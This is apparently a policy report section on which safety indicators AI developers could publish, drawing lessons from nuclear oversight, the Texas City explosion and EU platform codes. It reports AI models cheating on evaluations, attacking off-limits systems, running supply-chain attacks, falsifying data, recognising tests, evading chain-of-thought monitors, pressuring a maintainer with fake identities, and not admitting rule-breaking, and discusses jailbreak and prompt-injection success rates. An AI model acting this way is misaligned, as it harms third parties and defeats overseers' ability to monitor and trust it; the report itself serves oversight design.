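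Inspectors have found serious problems that the indicators did not show. Between 2001 and 2005 they reported more than 4,000 findings, of which 98 were worse than green and 12 were yellow or red. No indicator turned yellow or red in that period. At one plant, inspectors found that more than half of the reactor's operating crews had failed their annual examination. Inspectors also sometimes learn of problems late. One of the red findings was for the damage at Davis-Besse, which the plant's own workers had discovered.

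The two kinds of evidence can also reinforce each other. Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a watchdog group's review of the scheme's first decade, describes a plant where both indicators and inspections gave early warning of decline. Its owner, the Arizona Public Service Company, dismissed the results as isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. Extra inspections found several more problems, the plant fell further down the categories, and the company eventually replaced its senior managers. An indicator that is green more than 99% of the time can therefore be useful if someone investigates when it isn't.

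In 2025, 90 of the 95 U.S. reactors were in the best category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The NRC has taken the industry's good record as a reason to inspect less. In March 2026 it approved changes to its inspections. Together with changes made in 2025 and further proposals for security, these cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. At least two inspectors will stay at each plant.

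The staff had planned to improve the indicators first and then cut the inspections that the new indicators made unnecessary. King explains that they dropped the indicator overhaul after the industry pointed out that the NRC already had access to plant data, and moved on to the inspections. The changes end the separate procedure for verifying indicators, which had rarely found an error that affected a plant's category, and move its important parts into other inspections. They also reduce the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem at Davis-Besse.

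The inspection cuts may be reasonable for a fleet with half as many unplanned shutdowns as it once had. But inspectors supply much of the evidence that would reveal a decline in safety, so fewer inspections could make a decline harder to notice. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the Commission asked for a review of the combined effects, targeted for December 2028, and allowed staff to readjust the inspections if safety declines significantly.

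### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit that processed petrol ingredients. Flammable liquid shot out of a connected stack and formed a cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, many of them in temporary trailers nearby, and injured about 180.

By a common measure, the refinery had been getting safer. American companies calculate their personal-injury rate as the number of work injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. In 2004 Texas City's rate was the lowest in its history and well below the average for refineries. Most such injuries come from accidents like falls and cuts. Better boots and handrails can prevent many of them, but they don't reduce the risk of a tower overflowing.

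Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial equipment. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded in its 2007 report on the explosion that the low injury rate had given a misleading picture of process safety. At the board's urging, BP had also set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel found the same year that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its process safety was acceptable. It found weaknesses at all five of BP's American refineries, including four that a count of major explosions would have missed.

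Better warnings were available at Texas City. The board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that the tower had overfilled during most previous startups. The refinery had not investigated these events properly. Three people had also died in separate accidents there in 2004, the year of the record low injury rate.

The board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to jointly write a standard for better indicators. The union left the committee in 2009, complaining that the industry dominated it. The institute published the standard, API RP 754, in 2010, and it sorts indicators into four tiers.

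| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a large set quantity | A leak of flammable gas that starts a costly fire |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences, or above a smaller quantity | A leak that causes a minor injury |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure in a tower rises above its safe limit |
| 4 | How well staff and managers maintain the safeguards | The share of safety inspections that are overdue |

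Tiers 1 and 2 have common definitions and are meant for public reporting. Each site chooses its own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4 and uses them internally. Letting sites choose is sensible because two refineries with different equipment may not be able to compare their overdue inspections. But it means the public sees mostly lagging indicators and not the earliest warnings, which stay inside the company.

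Even Tier 1 events are too rare to show much about the safety of a single site. Suppose a typical refinery averages one every two years and a refinery twice as dangerous averages one a year. The typical refinery has a 61% chance of having no events in a given year, and the dangerous one still has a 37% chance, so a single clean year is weak evidence that a refinery is the safer kind. But 100 typical refineries would average 50 events a year in total and 100 of the dangerous ones would average 100, a difference that would be easy to see. Public counts of Tier 1 events are therefore better for judging an industry than for choosing which refinery to inspect.

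### What carries over to AI

The absence of catastrophes at an AI developer is weak evidence of safety, much as a few years without an accident are at a nuclear reactor. BP mistook falling injury rates at its refineries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents, and an AI developer could make a similar mistake. A falling rate of rude or mildly harmful answers would be welcome, but it would reveal little about whether the company's agents could break into another company's computers.

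When serious accidents are rare, near misses are more informative than accident counts, as were the eight releases that preceded the Texas City refinery explosion. If an agent gets out of its test environment and does no damage, the developer still learns that a safeguard failed. But a company with good monitoring will detect more near misses than a careless one. A rising count in incident reports might mean that the models are getting more dangerous or that the monitoring is improving, so readers also need to know how much activity the company monitored and how well.

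Testing safeguards directly avoids some of this difficulty, but the rule of three still applies. If 300 attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%. At that rate, up to 10,000 of every million attempts after release could succeed. The calculation assumes that the test attempts resemble the real ones. Attackers look for methods that work and share them, so the real success rate could be much higher.

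Nuclear engineers also have the advantage of knowing a great deal about how reactors fail. They can break an accident into steps and estimate the chance of each. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years, and its backup generators all fail together one time in 1,000 when needed. The plant would then lose all power about once in 20,000 years. If tests showed that the generators failed together one time in 100, the figure would become once in 2,000 years. Engineers can therefore use a leading indicator, such as generator test results, to estimate how much the risk of an accident has changed.

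These estimates can go badly wrong. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and the resulting tsunami flooded most of the generators, so the failures were not independent. GAO also concluded that the NRC had relied partly on incomplete and faulty risk analysis when it let Davis-Besse delay its shutdown. Even so, AI has no comparable estimates. Nobody has a reliable list of the ways an advanced model could cause a disaster, so nobody can calculate how much safer the world becomes when a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour instead of 80%.

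AI models also change much faster than reactors. The NRC has 25 years of indicators for a fleet whose basic designs have hardly changed, whereas a developer may replace its best model within months. A clean record for the old model is only weak evidence about the new one, because the new one may have abilities the old one lacked. Models have also sometimes behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested, which reactor equipment does not do.

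AI safeguards are in one respect easier to test than a nuclear reactor's, because a developer can attack them thousands of times at modest cost, while engineers can't cause thousands of reactor accidents to see how often the safeguards hold. If 3,000 varied attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate for attacks of that kind is about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The developer would have to repeat the tests for each new model and whenever attackers invent a new method.

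## Which numbers an AI developer could report, and what each would show

A developer could publish hundreds of figures about safety. Six are realistic candidates for an agreement, because developers or government testers already produce something like each of them:

- scores on dangerous-capability evaluations
- the success rate of attacks on safeguards
- rates of unauthorised or deceptive behaviour in tests
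- the share of AI agents' activity that the developer monitors
- incidents, and the time taken to fix them
- the share of AI research that AI does

Risk managers in other industries separate key risk indicators, which track how large a danger is, from key control indicators, which track how well a defence works. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers link the two in advance. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model to the public if it can break into a well-defended network by itself, unless its safeguards stop 99.9% of requests for such attacks.

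OpenAI already has a link of this kind, though in words rather than numbers. It released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a document describing a developer's tests of a model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), company policy required safeguards even for use by OpenAI's own staff because of the model's hacking ability.

### Scores on dangerous-capability evaluations

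In these evaluations, testers choose harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and count how many the model completes. They give the model tools and a limit on computing time, and usually turn its safeguards off. A higher score means more danger, so a developer with a target to meet would want a low score and could get one by testing less thoroughly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, has shown that raising the limit on computing time changes the measured capability, and says it also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

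The scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can run. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

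| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, and 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A developer that published only "11.3 hours" would have accurately reported the result of METR's standard method, but readers would not have known how uncertain that figure was.

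A capability score also stops being useful once a model gets everything right. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. GPT-6.2 Astra cracked it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and Sol failed every time.

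The success rate went from 0% to 100% in one generation and can't rise further, even if the next model is more dangerous. Cost and time can still differ between models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. More people can afford to try a cheaper attack, so cost per success would be a good figure to report alongside the success rate.

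Even a score of 100% needs a description of the test. The Zero Energy test had no human defenders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

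The tests themselves can be faulty too. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks, or standard sets of programming tasks, partly to track whether its models are approaching dangerous levels of ability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI abandoned one popular benchmark, largely because models had seen material from the test during training. It recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

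OpenAI then audited the replacement. Its automated review, in which a researcher made the final decisions, judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate team of software engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions over details missing from the instructions, while others accepted incomplete solutions. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had been copying answers from the projects' histories. This led the analysis firm Artificial Analysis to remove the test from its rankings before OpenAI withdrew its support.

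A suspect score can still correctly indicate that a model is strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra may have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A developer could reasonably publish both results, and the gap between them would help readers judge how much the model had memorised.

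### Attack success against safeguards

Testers try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, and report the share of attempts that succeed. A low share is good, but it can be much less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can keep trying.

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In general, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt.

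| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a safeguard makes each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may be enough to stop someone typing requests by hand, especially if the developer bans accounts after a few suspicious requests. It helps much less against someone who has automated the attack.

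Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 63%. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work. But 100 slight variations of the same trick may all fail for the same reason, and then the true figure would be far lower.

Astra's system card shows how much the choice of figure matters. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, measured how well Astra resists instructions hidden in web pages or files that an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks on a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally hard, Astra's figure would be about 0.6% per attempt. A developer could truthfully publish either Astra figure, but the per-attempt one looks better because it is about 14 times lower.

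In OpenAI's own tests of similar attacks, the model's average resistance rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18, though the improvement looks small when reported as resistance rates. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts would fall from 98% to 19%.

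The rate can also fall because the attacks are out of date. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of prompts that attacking programs had designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. The company partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in training. It also ran separate tests with attackers that could adapt to the model's answers. A developer that did neither could lower its rate every year just by training its models to resist last year's attacks.

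A developer can also easily lower the rate by making its model refuse more requests of every kind. A model that refuses all chemistry questions won't help anyone make a chemical weapon, but it also won't help students learn chemistry. Reporting the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses would reveal this problem, and OpenAI reports a measure of that share.

When testers eventually break every system, a count of broken systems can't show progress, so the effort needed to break each one is more informative. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, which covers AISI's first trends report, says that AISI's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of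 models.

Testers may also miss a weakness if they examine each defence separately, so scores for individual defences could look good even when a combined attack would work. In July 2025 the American testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its experts first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent. This attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

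### Unauthorised or deceptive behaviour

Testers can also give a model a task that it could finish by breaking a rule, and count how often it breaks the rule. A person or another AI model reads the record of each run and decides whether the behaviour was acceptable. The result is a rate, such as the share of runs in which the model attacked a computer it had no permission to access.

In September 2026 AISI published results from a simulation in which models were given a difficult hacking exercise. It tested whether they would attack targets outside the exercise by planting malicious code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that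 normally block this activity.

OpenAI had tested something similar and found the opposite. It gave models very hard hacking problems and placed an easier prize in a nearby system that was off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. (OpenAI's launch page gives 48% for Sol, so even the same company's figures for one test can differ.)

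| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack on a simulated outside target | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacked an off-limits system during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work for staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo Research: falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

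Astra looks better in four of these tests and much worse in the fifth. All five results could be accurate, because a model may stay within one kind of boundary and cross another. OpenAI developed its off-limits test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It didn't build training exercises to match that test, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. If a developer could choose its own indicator after seeing these results, it would have a reason to leave out AISI's.

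The wording of the instructions can also change the rate. According to the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) in AISI's testing when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. (The 12% and the 29.2% are both for unclear instructions, so AISI must have counted different runs or different behaviour.) A developer could therefore cut its reported rate thirtyfold by writing clearer test instructions, even if its customers still wrote vague ones.

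Clearer instructions are a real safety improvement if they reach customers as well. OpenAI found that giving models a policy on when to ask for approval reduced bad outcomes in simulated office work from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra and from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol. But asking isn't enough if the model doesn't wait for a proper answer. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

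Developers can't rely on a model's own account to find out how often it breaks rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which every model sometimes went out of scope or did something the rules forbade. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI used an AI monitor to find these cases and treats the figures as lower bounds, since the monitor probably missed some. A better monitor would raise the rates even if the models stayed the same.

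### Do safety scores just follow capability?

A higher score on a safety benchmark may show only that a model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of language models' results on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score per model. Scores on many popular safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, closely followed this capability score. A developer could therefore train a more capable model, do no extra safety work, and present the higher scores as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

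The finding never held for every benchmark. For example, more capable models did worse on safety in a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more. Results from 2026 complicate the finding further. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter considerably. Astra, which is more capable than Sol, did better than Sol on some behaviour tests and worse on another.

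A likely explanation is that many of the older benchmarks tested knowledge of the right answer, while the newer tests measure what a model does when breaking a rule would help it. Lack of knowledge is rarely the problem. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered the limits of its task and attacked anyway. The 2024 method is still a simple check. If a developer's safety score rises exactly in line with its mathematics score, readers have reason to ask what the developer did for safety beyond improving the model's general capability.

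### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and testers can see this when a model mentions it in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra before its release. At Astra's highest effort setting, 50.6% of its runs included such a mention. At the next setting down, 41.1% did, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

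Apollo also found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. Because the model often recognised that it was being tested, and the testing period was short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence about the model either way.

A model that recognizes a test can look either safer or less safe than it is. It may behave unusually well because it expects to be graded, or it may attack a target because it thinks the environment is simulated and nobody will be hurt. AISI named this as the main limitation of its 29.2% figure. It also points out that models from other companies have taken real actions outside their scope after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation does not guarantee safety.

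OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and letting each model produce the next step. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check makes the improvement more believable, but it can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

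METR found Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and shared them, which suggested that the company would also notice worse ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to hide them. On this view, a falling rate of misbehaviour could be good or bad news, and readers would need to know how well the developer can detect misbehaviour that a model tries to hide.

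### Share of agent activity monitored

This is the indicator from the earlier example, in which a company raised its coverage from 70% to 90%. OpenAI has already reached 100% for Astra, since it monitors all use of the model with tools, inside the company and by customers.

But the same system card reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and it has more control over what it writes there. Forkast reports that when testers told Astra to evade a monitor that reads only its reasoning, the monitor's recall (the share of misbehaviour it caught) fell below 11%, compared with close to 100% for Sol.

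The 11% isn't an estimate of how well OpenAI's real monitor works, because that monitor also sees the model's actions and most users don't tell a model to hide from it. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious from the actions alone. It is less confident about subtler problems, such as a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, because poor work can look like an honest mistake.

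Multiplying coverage by recall gives a better figure. Suppose a developer monitors 70% of activity and the monitor catches 80% of the misbehaviour it sees. It catches 56% of all misbehaviour. A year later it monitors everything, but a new model is harder to read and recall has dropped to 50%. It now catches 50%. Coverage has risen by 30 points and the developer is catching less. (This assumes that misbehaviour is spread evenly. If the unmonitored 30% contained the riskiest work, the first year was worse than it looks.)

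Developers can estimate recall by planting misbehaviour, as in the monitor trials described earlier, but some of the planted examples should show a model trying to avoid detection. Outsiders can do some of this work too. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking frontier developers' internal monitors.

A monitor that raises an alarm about everything catches all misbehaviour, so it has perfect recall. But if it raises 10,000 alarms a day and staff can read 200, the company has little idea what its agents are doing. Alongside recall, a developer could therefore report how many serious alarms a person examined, how quickly they did so, and what share of the alarms turned out to be false.

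### Incidents and the time to fix them

An incident report describes something that really happened, so test awareness is less of a problem, but counting incidents is harder than it sounds. In 2026, during one of AISI's own routine hacking evaluations, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. An agent did something unsanctioned in 10 of the 122 runs, and investigators listed 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The same event could therefore be reported as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to try to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

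A developer could honestly report this as one incident, 10 or 19. Because the attempts failed, it could also report none if the agreement counted only cases that caused damage. A developer might halve its reported total by switching definitions, so an agreement needs to set the definition before counting begins.

The total also depends on how much a company's agents do and, as with near misses in other industries, on how hard the company looks for incidents. If incidents double from 10 to 20 while agents carry out ten times as many tasks, the rate per task falls by 80%. But the number of people affected may still have doubled, and a regulator might care about that. Both the count and the rate are therefore worth publishing, along with the share of activity the company monitored.

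Time to fix has similar problems, and the first is deciding when to start counting. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April. A company that discovers a breach after three months and closes the gap two days later could report a fix time of two days, counting from the discovery, or about three months, counting from the breach.

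Averages can hide the cases that matter most. If a company fixes eight of ten incidents in two days each and leaves the other two open for 200 days, the median time to fix is two days, and it would still be two days if those two stayed open for another year. Reporting the age of the oldest serious incident still open would reveal such delays.

What counts as a fix is also unclear. In one of AISI's cyber tests, a faulty setup made the task impossible, and a model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service. AISI has since closed that route by strengthening its security, but it thinks that training away the model's tendency to look for such routes may not be easy. A developer could mark an incident as closed after blocking the route without changing the model's behaviour, so it should report whether it reran the situation and how often the behaviour recurred.

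Descriptions of incidents may be more valuable than a count of them. An account of what the agent was doing, what it tried and which safeguard failed lets other testers look for the same fault elsewhere. AISI built the test that gave 29.2% for Astra from real cases in which models had attacked software projects, which it could not have done from a figure such as "four incidents this quarter". AISI cautions that tests built this way find only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

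### Share of AI research done by AI

Governments may want this figure because AI systems that build their successors could speed up progress and leave people with less control over it. A higher share suggests that the other five indicators could soon be out of date, though it isn't unsafe in itself.

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. One piece of such evidence is the share of code that AI writes, which has passed 80% at Anthropic. Code is easy to count, but it varies greatly in importance. Thousands of lines of routine tests written by AI raise the share a lot, and the share leaves out work such as choosing which experiment to run.

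The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 64% of the original time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

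Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is meant to measure something closer to responsibility. By this index, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising the work. This is more informative than a share of code, but someone has to decide what counts as leading, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A new model that gave higher ratings would raise the index even if the work stayed the same. Human experts could check for this by rating a sample of the same projects without seeing the model's ratings.

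In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR cites its own research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys of this kind. METR also criticises the report's argument for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. A government that waited for the automated share of research to approach 100% might therefore react too late.

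Two other figures would help if reported alongside AI's share of the work. One is how long the developer takes to achieve a given improvement, compared with a year earlier and allowing for any extra computing power. The other is the percentage of AI-written changes that a person reviewed before use, with the number of serious faults found later. If AI's share of the work rises while review falls, people are losing oversight, which AI's share alone wouldn't show.

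### The indicators and their companions

| Indicator | What goes in | What comes out | How it can move while safety doesn't | Companion figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability score | Tasks, tools, computing budget, scoring rules | Share of tasks solved, or a time horizon | Less computing time; contaminated or broken tasks; a new rule on cheating | Cheating rate, results under each scoring rule, cost per success |
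| Attack success rate | A set of attacks and the safeguards in use | Share of attempts that succeed | Old attacks; refusing everything; quoting one attempt instead of many | Success over 100 attempts, expert hours to first break, refusals of legitimate requests |
| Unauthorised or deceptive behaviour | Test situations, instructions, a grader | Share of runs with a violation | Clearer instructions in tests only; a model that recognises the test | Rate of test recognition, results from a test the developer didn't choose |
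| Activity monitored | Records of what agents do | Share that someone or something checks | Full coverage by a monitor that misses more | Recall on planted misbehaviour, false alarms, alarms a person examined |
| Incidents and time to fix | Detected events and a definition | A count and a number of days | A narrower definition; less searching; a late start to the clock | Amount of activity monitored, time to detection, age of the oldest open case |
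| AI research done by AI | Code or projects, and someone to rate them | Share that AI wrote or led | More routine code; more generous ratings | Speed of progress, share of changes that people reviewed |

Adding all the companion figures would bring the total to about 20, and staff might then work on what is counted and neglect the rest. A government could start with the pairs that are hardest to improve separately, such as monitoring coverage and recall. It could also withhold some tests from the developer, because in this field a result from an unfamiliar test is often more informative than another year of results from a familiar one.

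### When measurements changed a decision

Flawed tests can still be good enough to act on. In August 2026, internal evaluations of Astra, together with expert judgement, led OpenAI to conclude that it couldn't rule out the most serious level of hacking ability in its policy. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made this conclusion public the next day. OpenAI tightened its security and paused any internal work with the model if that work didn't meet the new requirements. It could take these steps without knowing Astra's exact ability because it only needed to know that the old safeguards might not be enough.

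The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger example because it affected a product. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release after it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also attributes the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. A bad result stopped the release even though models can recognise behaviour tests of this sort and developers can word them to their advantage.

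The tests only partly explain the outcome. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and in late September Australia's prime minister confirmed that one had also got into a government health statistics portal. After that, releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its limits would have put the company's reputation at risk, as well as other people. The same test result might have had less effect in a year without such incidents.

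The case also shows the limits of public reporting, since the news came from a newspaper, not from a report OpenAI was required to make. An agreement that required figures only for released models would have produced nothing about GPT-6.1 Astra, although its results were probably among the most useful OpenAI had. An agreement could require developers to also report tests of models they decide not to release. It could also have them write down, before testing starts, what result would make them delay.

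## What form the report takes and who may read it

Even well-chosen figures are of little use if a report leaves half of them out or if only the company's managers can read it. Online platforms are the closest precedent for AI developers because they have reported for years under two European Union codes that they helped write, one on illegal hate speech and one on disinformation.

### Testing platforms with known cases

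The European Commission agreed the hate-speech code with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube on 31 May 2016. TikTok, Snapchat, LinkedIn and others joined later (Pingen, 2021, *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*). The companies promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the content where necessary.

In each monitoring round, the European Commission had organisations in different EU countries test the platforms by an agreed method, so it didn't rely on the companies' own figures. The organisations reported posts they considered illegal and recorded how the platform responded. In the seventh round, in 2022, 36 organisations from 21 member states reported posts, according to the Commission's *Seventh evaluation of the Code of Conduct*. The Commission published the results in *Countering illegal hate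 speech online* (2022).

| Share of notices | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed within 24 hours | 90.4% | 81% | 64.4% |
| Led to removal | 71% | 62.5% | 63.6% |

The figures were useful because they showed that the platforms had become slower. The target was much less useful, because the companies had promised only to review most notices in time. They still met it at 64.4%, although the share had fallen by 26 percentage points in two years.

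The averages can also mislead. The average removal rate rose slightly between 2021 and 2022, although most platforms removed a smaller share in 2022. YouTube was the exception, and its improvement may have pulled up the average. With a few thousand notices in each round, a one-point change could also be due to chance.

The method worked because the testers knew how many notices they had sent, which gave them a total from which to calculate percentages. Developers can do the same when they plant misbehaviour to test a monitor. But the notices covered only a sample of what the testers found, and posts that nobody reported were not counted. A score of 100% is not ideal either, because a platform could reach it by deleting everything anyone complained about, including a lot of lawful speech.

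### Two million removals

The disinformation code dates from 2018, and a stronger version followed in 2022. Signatories report numbers, called service level indicators, such as how many fake accounts a platform removed in Portugal. They also give written answers, called qualitative reporting elements, such as how the platform decides that an account is fake. Readers need both, because a platform that widens its definition of "fake" will remove more accounts even if nothing else changes.

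Suppose two platforms each report that they removed 2 million false posts in six months.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts published | 2.5 million | 20 million |
| Removed | 2 million | 2 million |
| Missed | 0.5 million | 18 million |
| Views of removed posts before removal | 10 million | 400 million |
| Views of missed posts | 50 million | 1.8 billion |

Platform A removed 80% of the false posts and Platform B removed 10%. Users of B saw false posts 2.2 billion times, about 37 times as often as users of A. Readers can't see any of this from the figure of 2 million. The trend can mislead them too. If B had removed 1 million of 5 million false posts in the previous period, the number of posts it removed would have doubled while the share fell from 20% to 10%.

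A platform can't count the posts it missed, but it can estimate how often people see them by having reviewers check the posts in a random sample of views. If they find 20 false posts in 10,000 views, the estimated rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12% to 0.31%. Meta and YouTube have published such estimates for some content that breaks their rules. Disinformation is harder to measure this way because reviewers have to establish what is true.

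To address this gap, the 2022 code called for structural indicators, which would measure its overall effect on disinformation in Europe. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2024), the service level indicators applied immediately, but the signatories still had to develop the structural ones, with a first measurement due in spring 2023. Platforms therefore began by counting their own activity, which was easier.

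If a developer announces that it has blocked 2 million dangerous requests, readers would still want to know how many such requests arrived, how many got an answer, and how dangerous those answers were.

### What outsiders found in the platforms' reports

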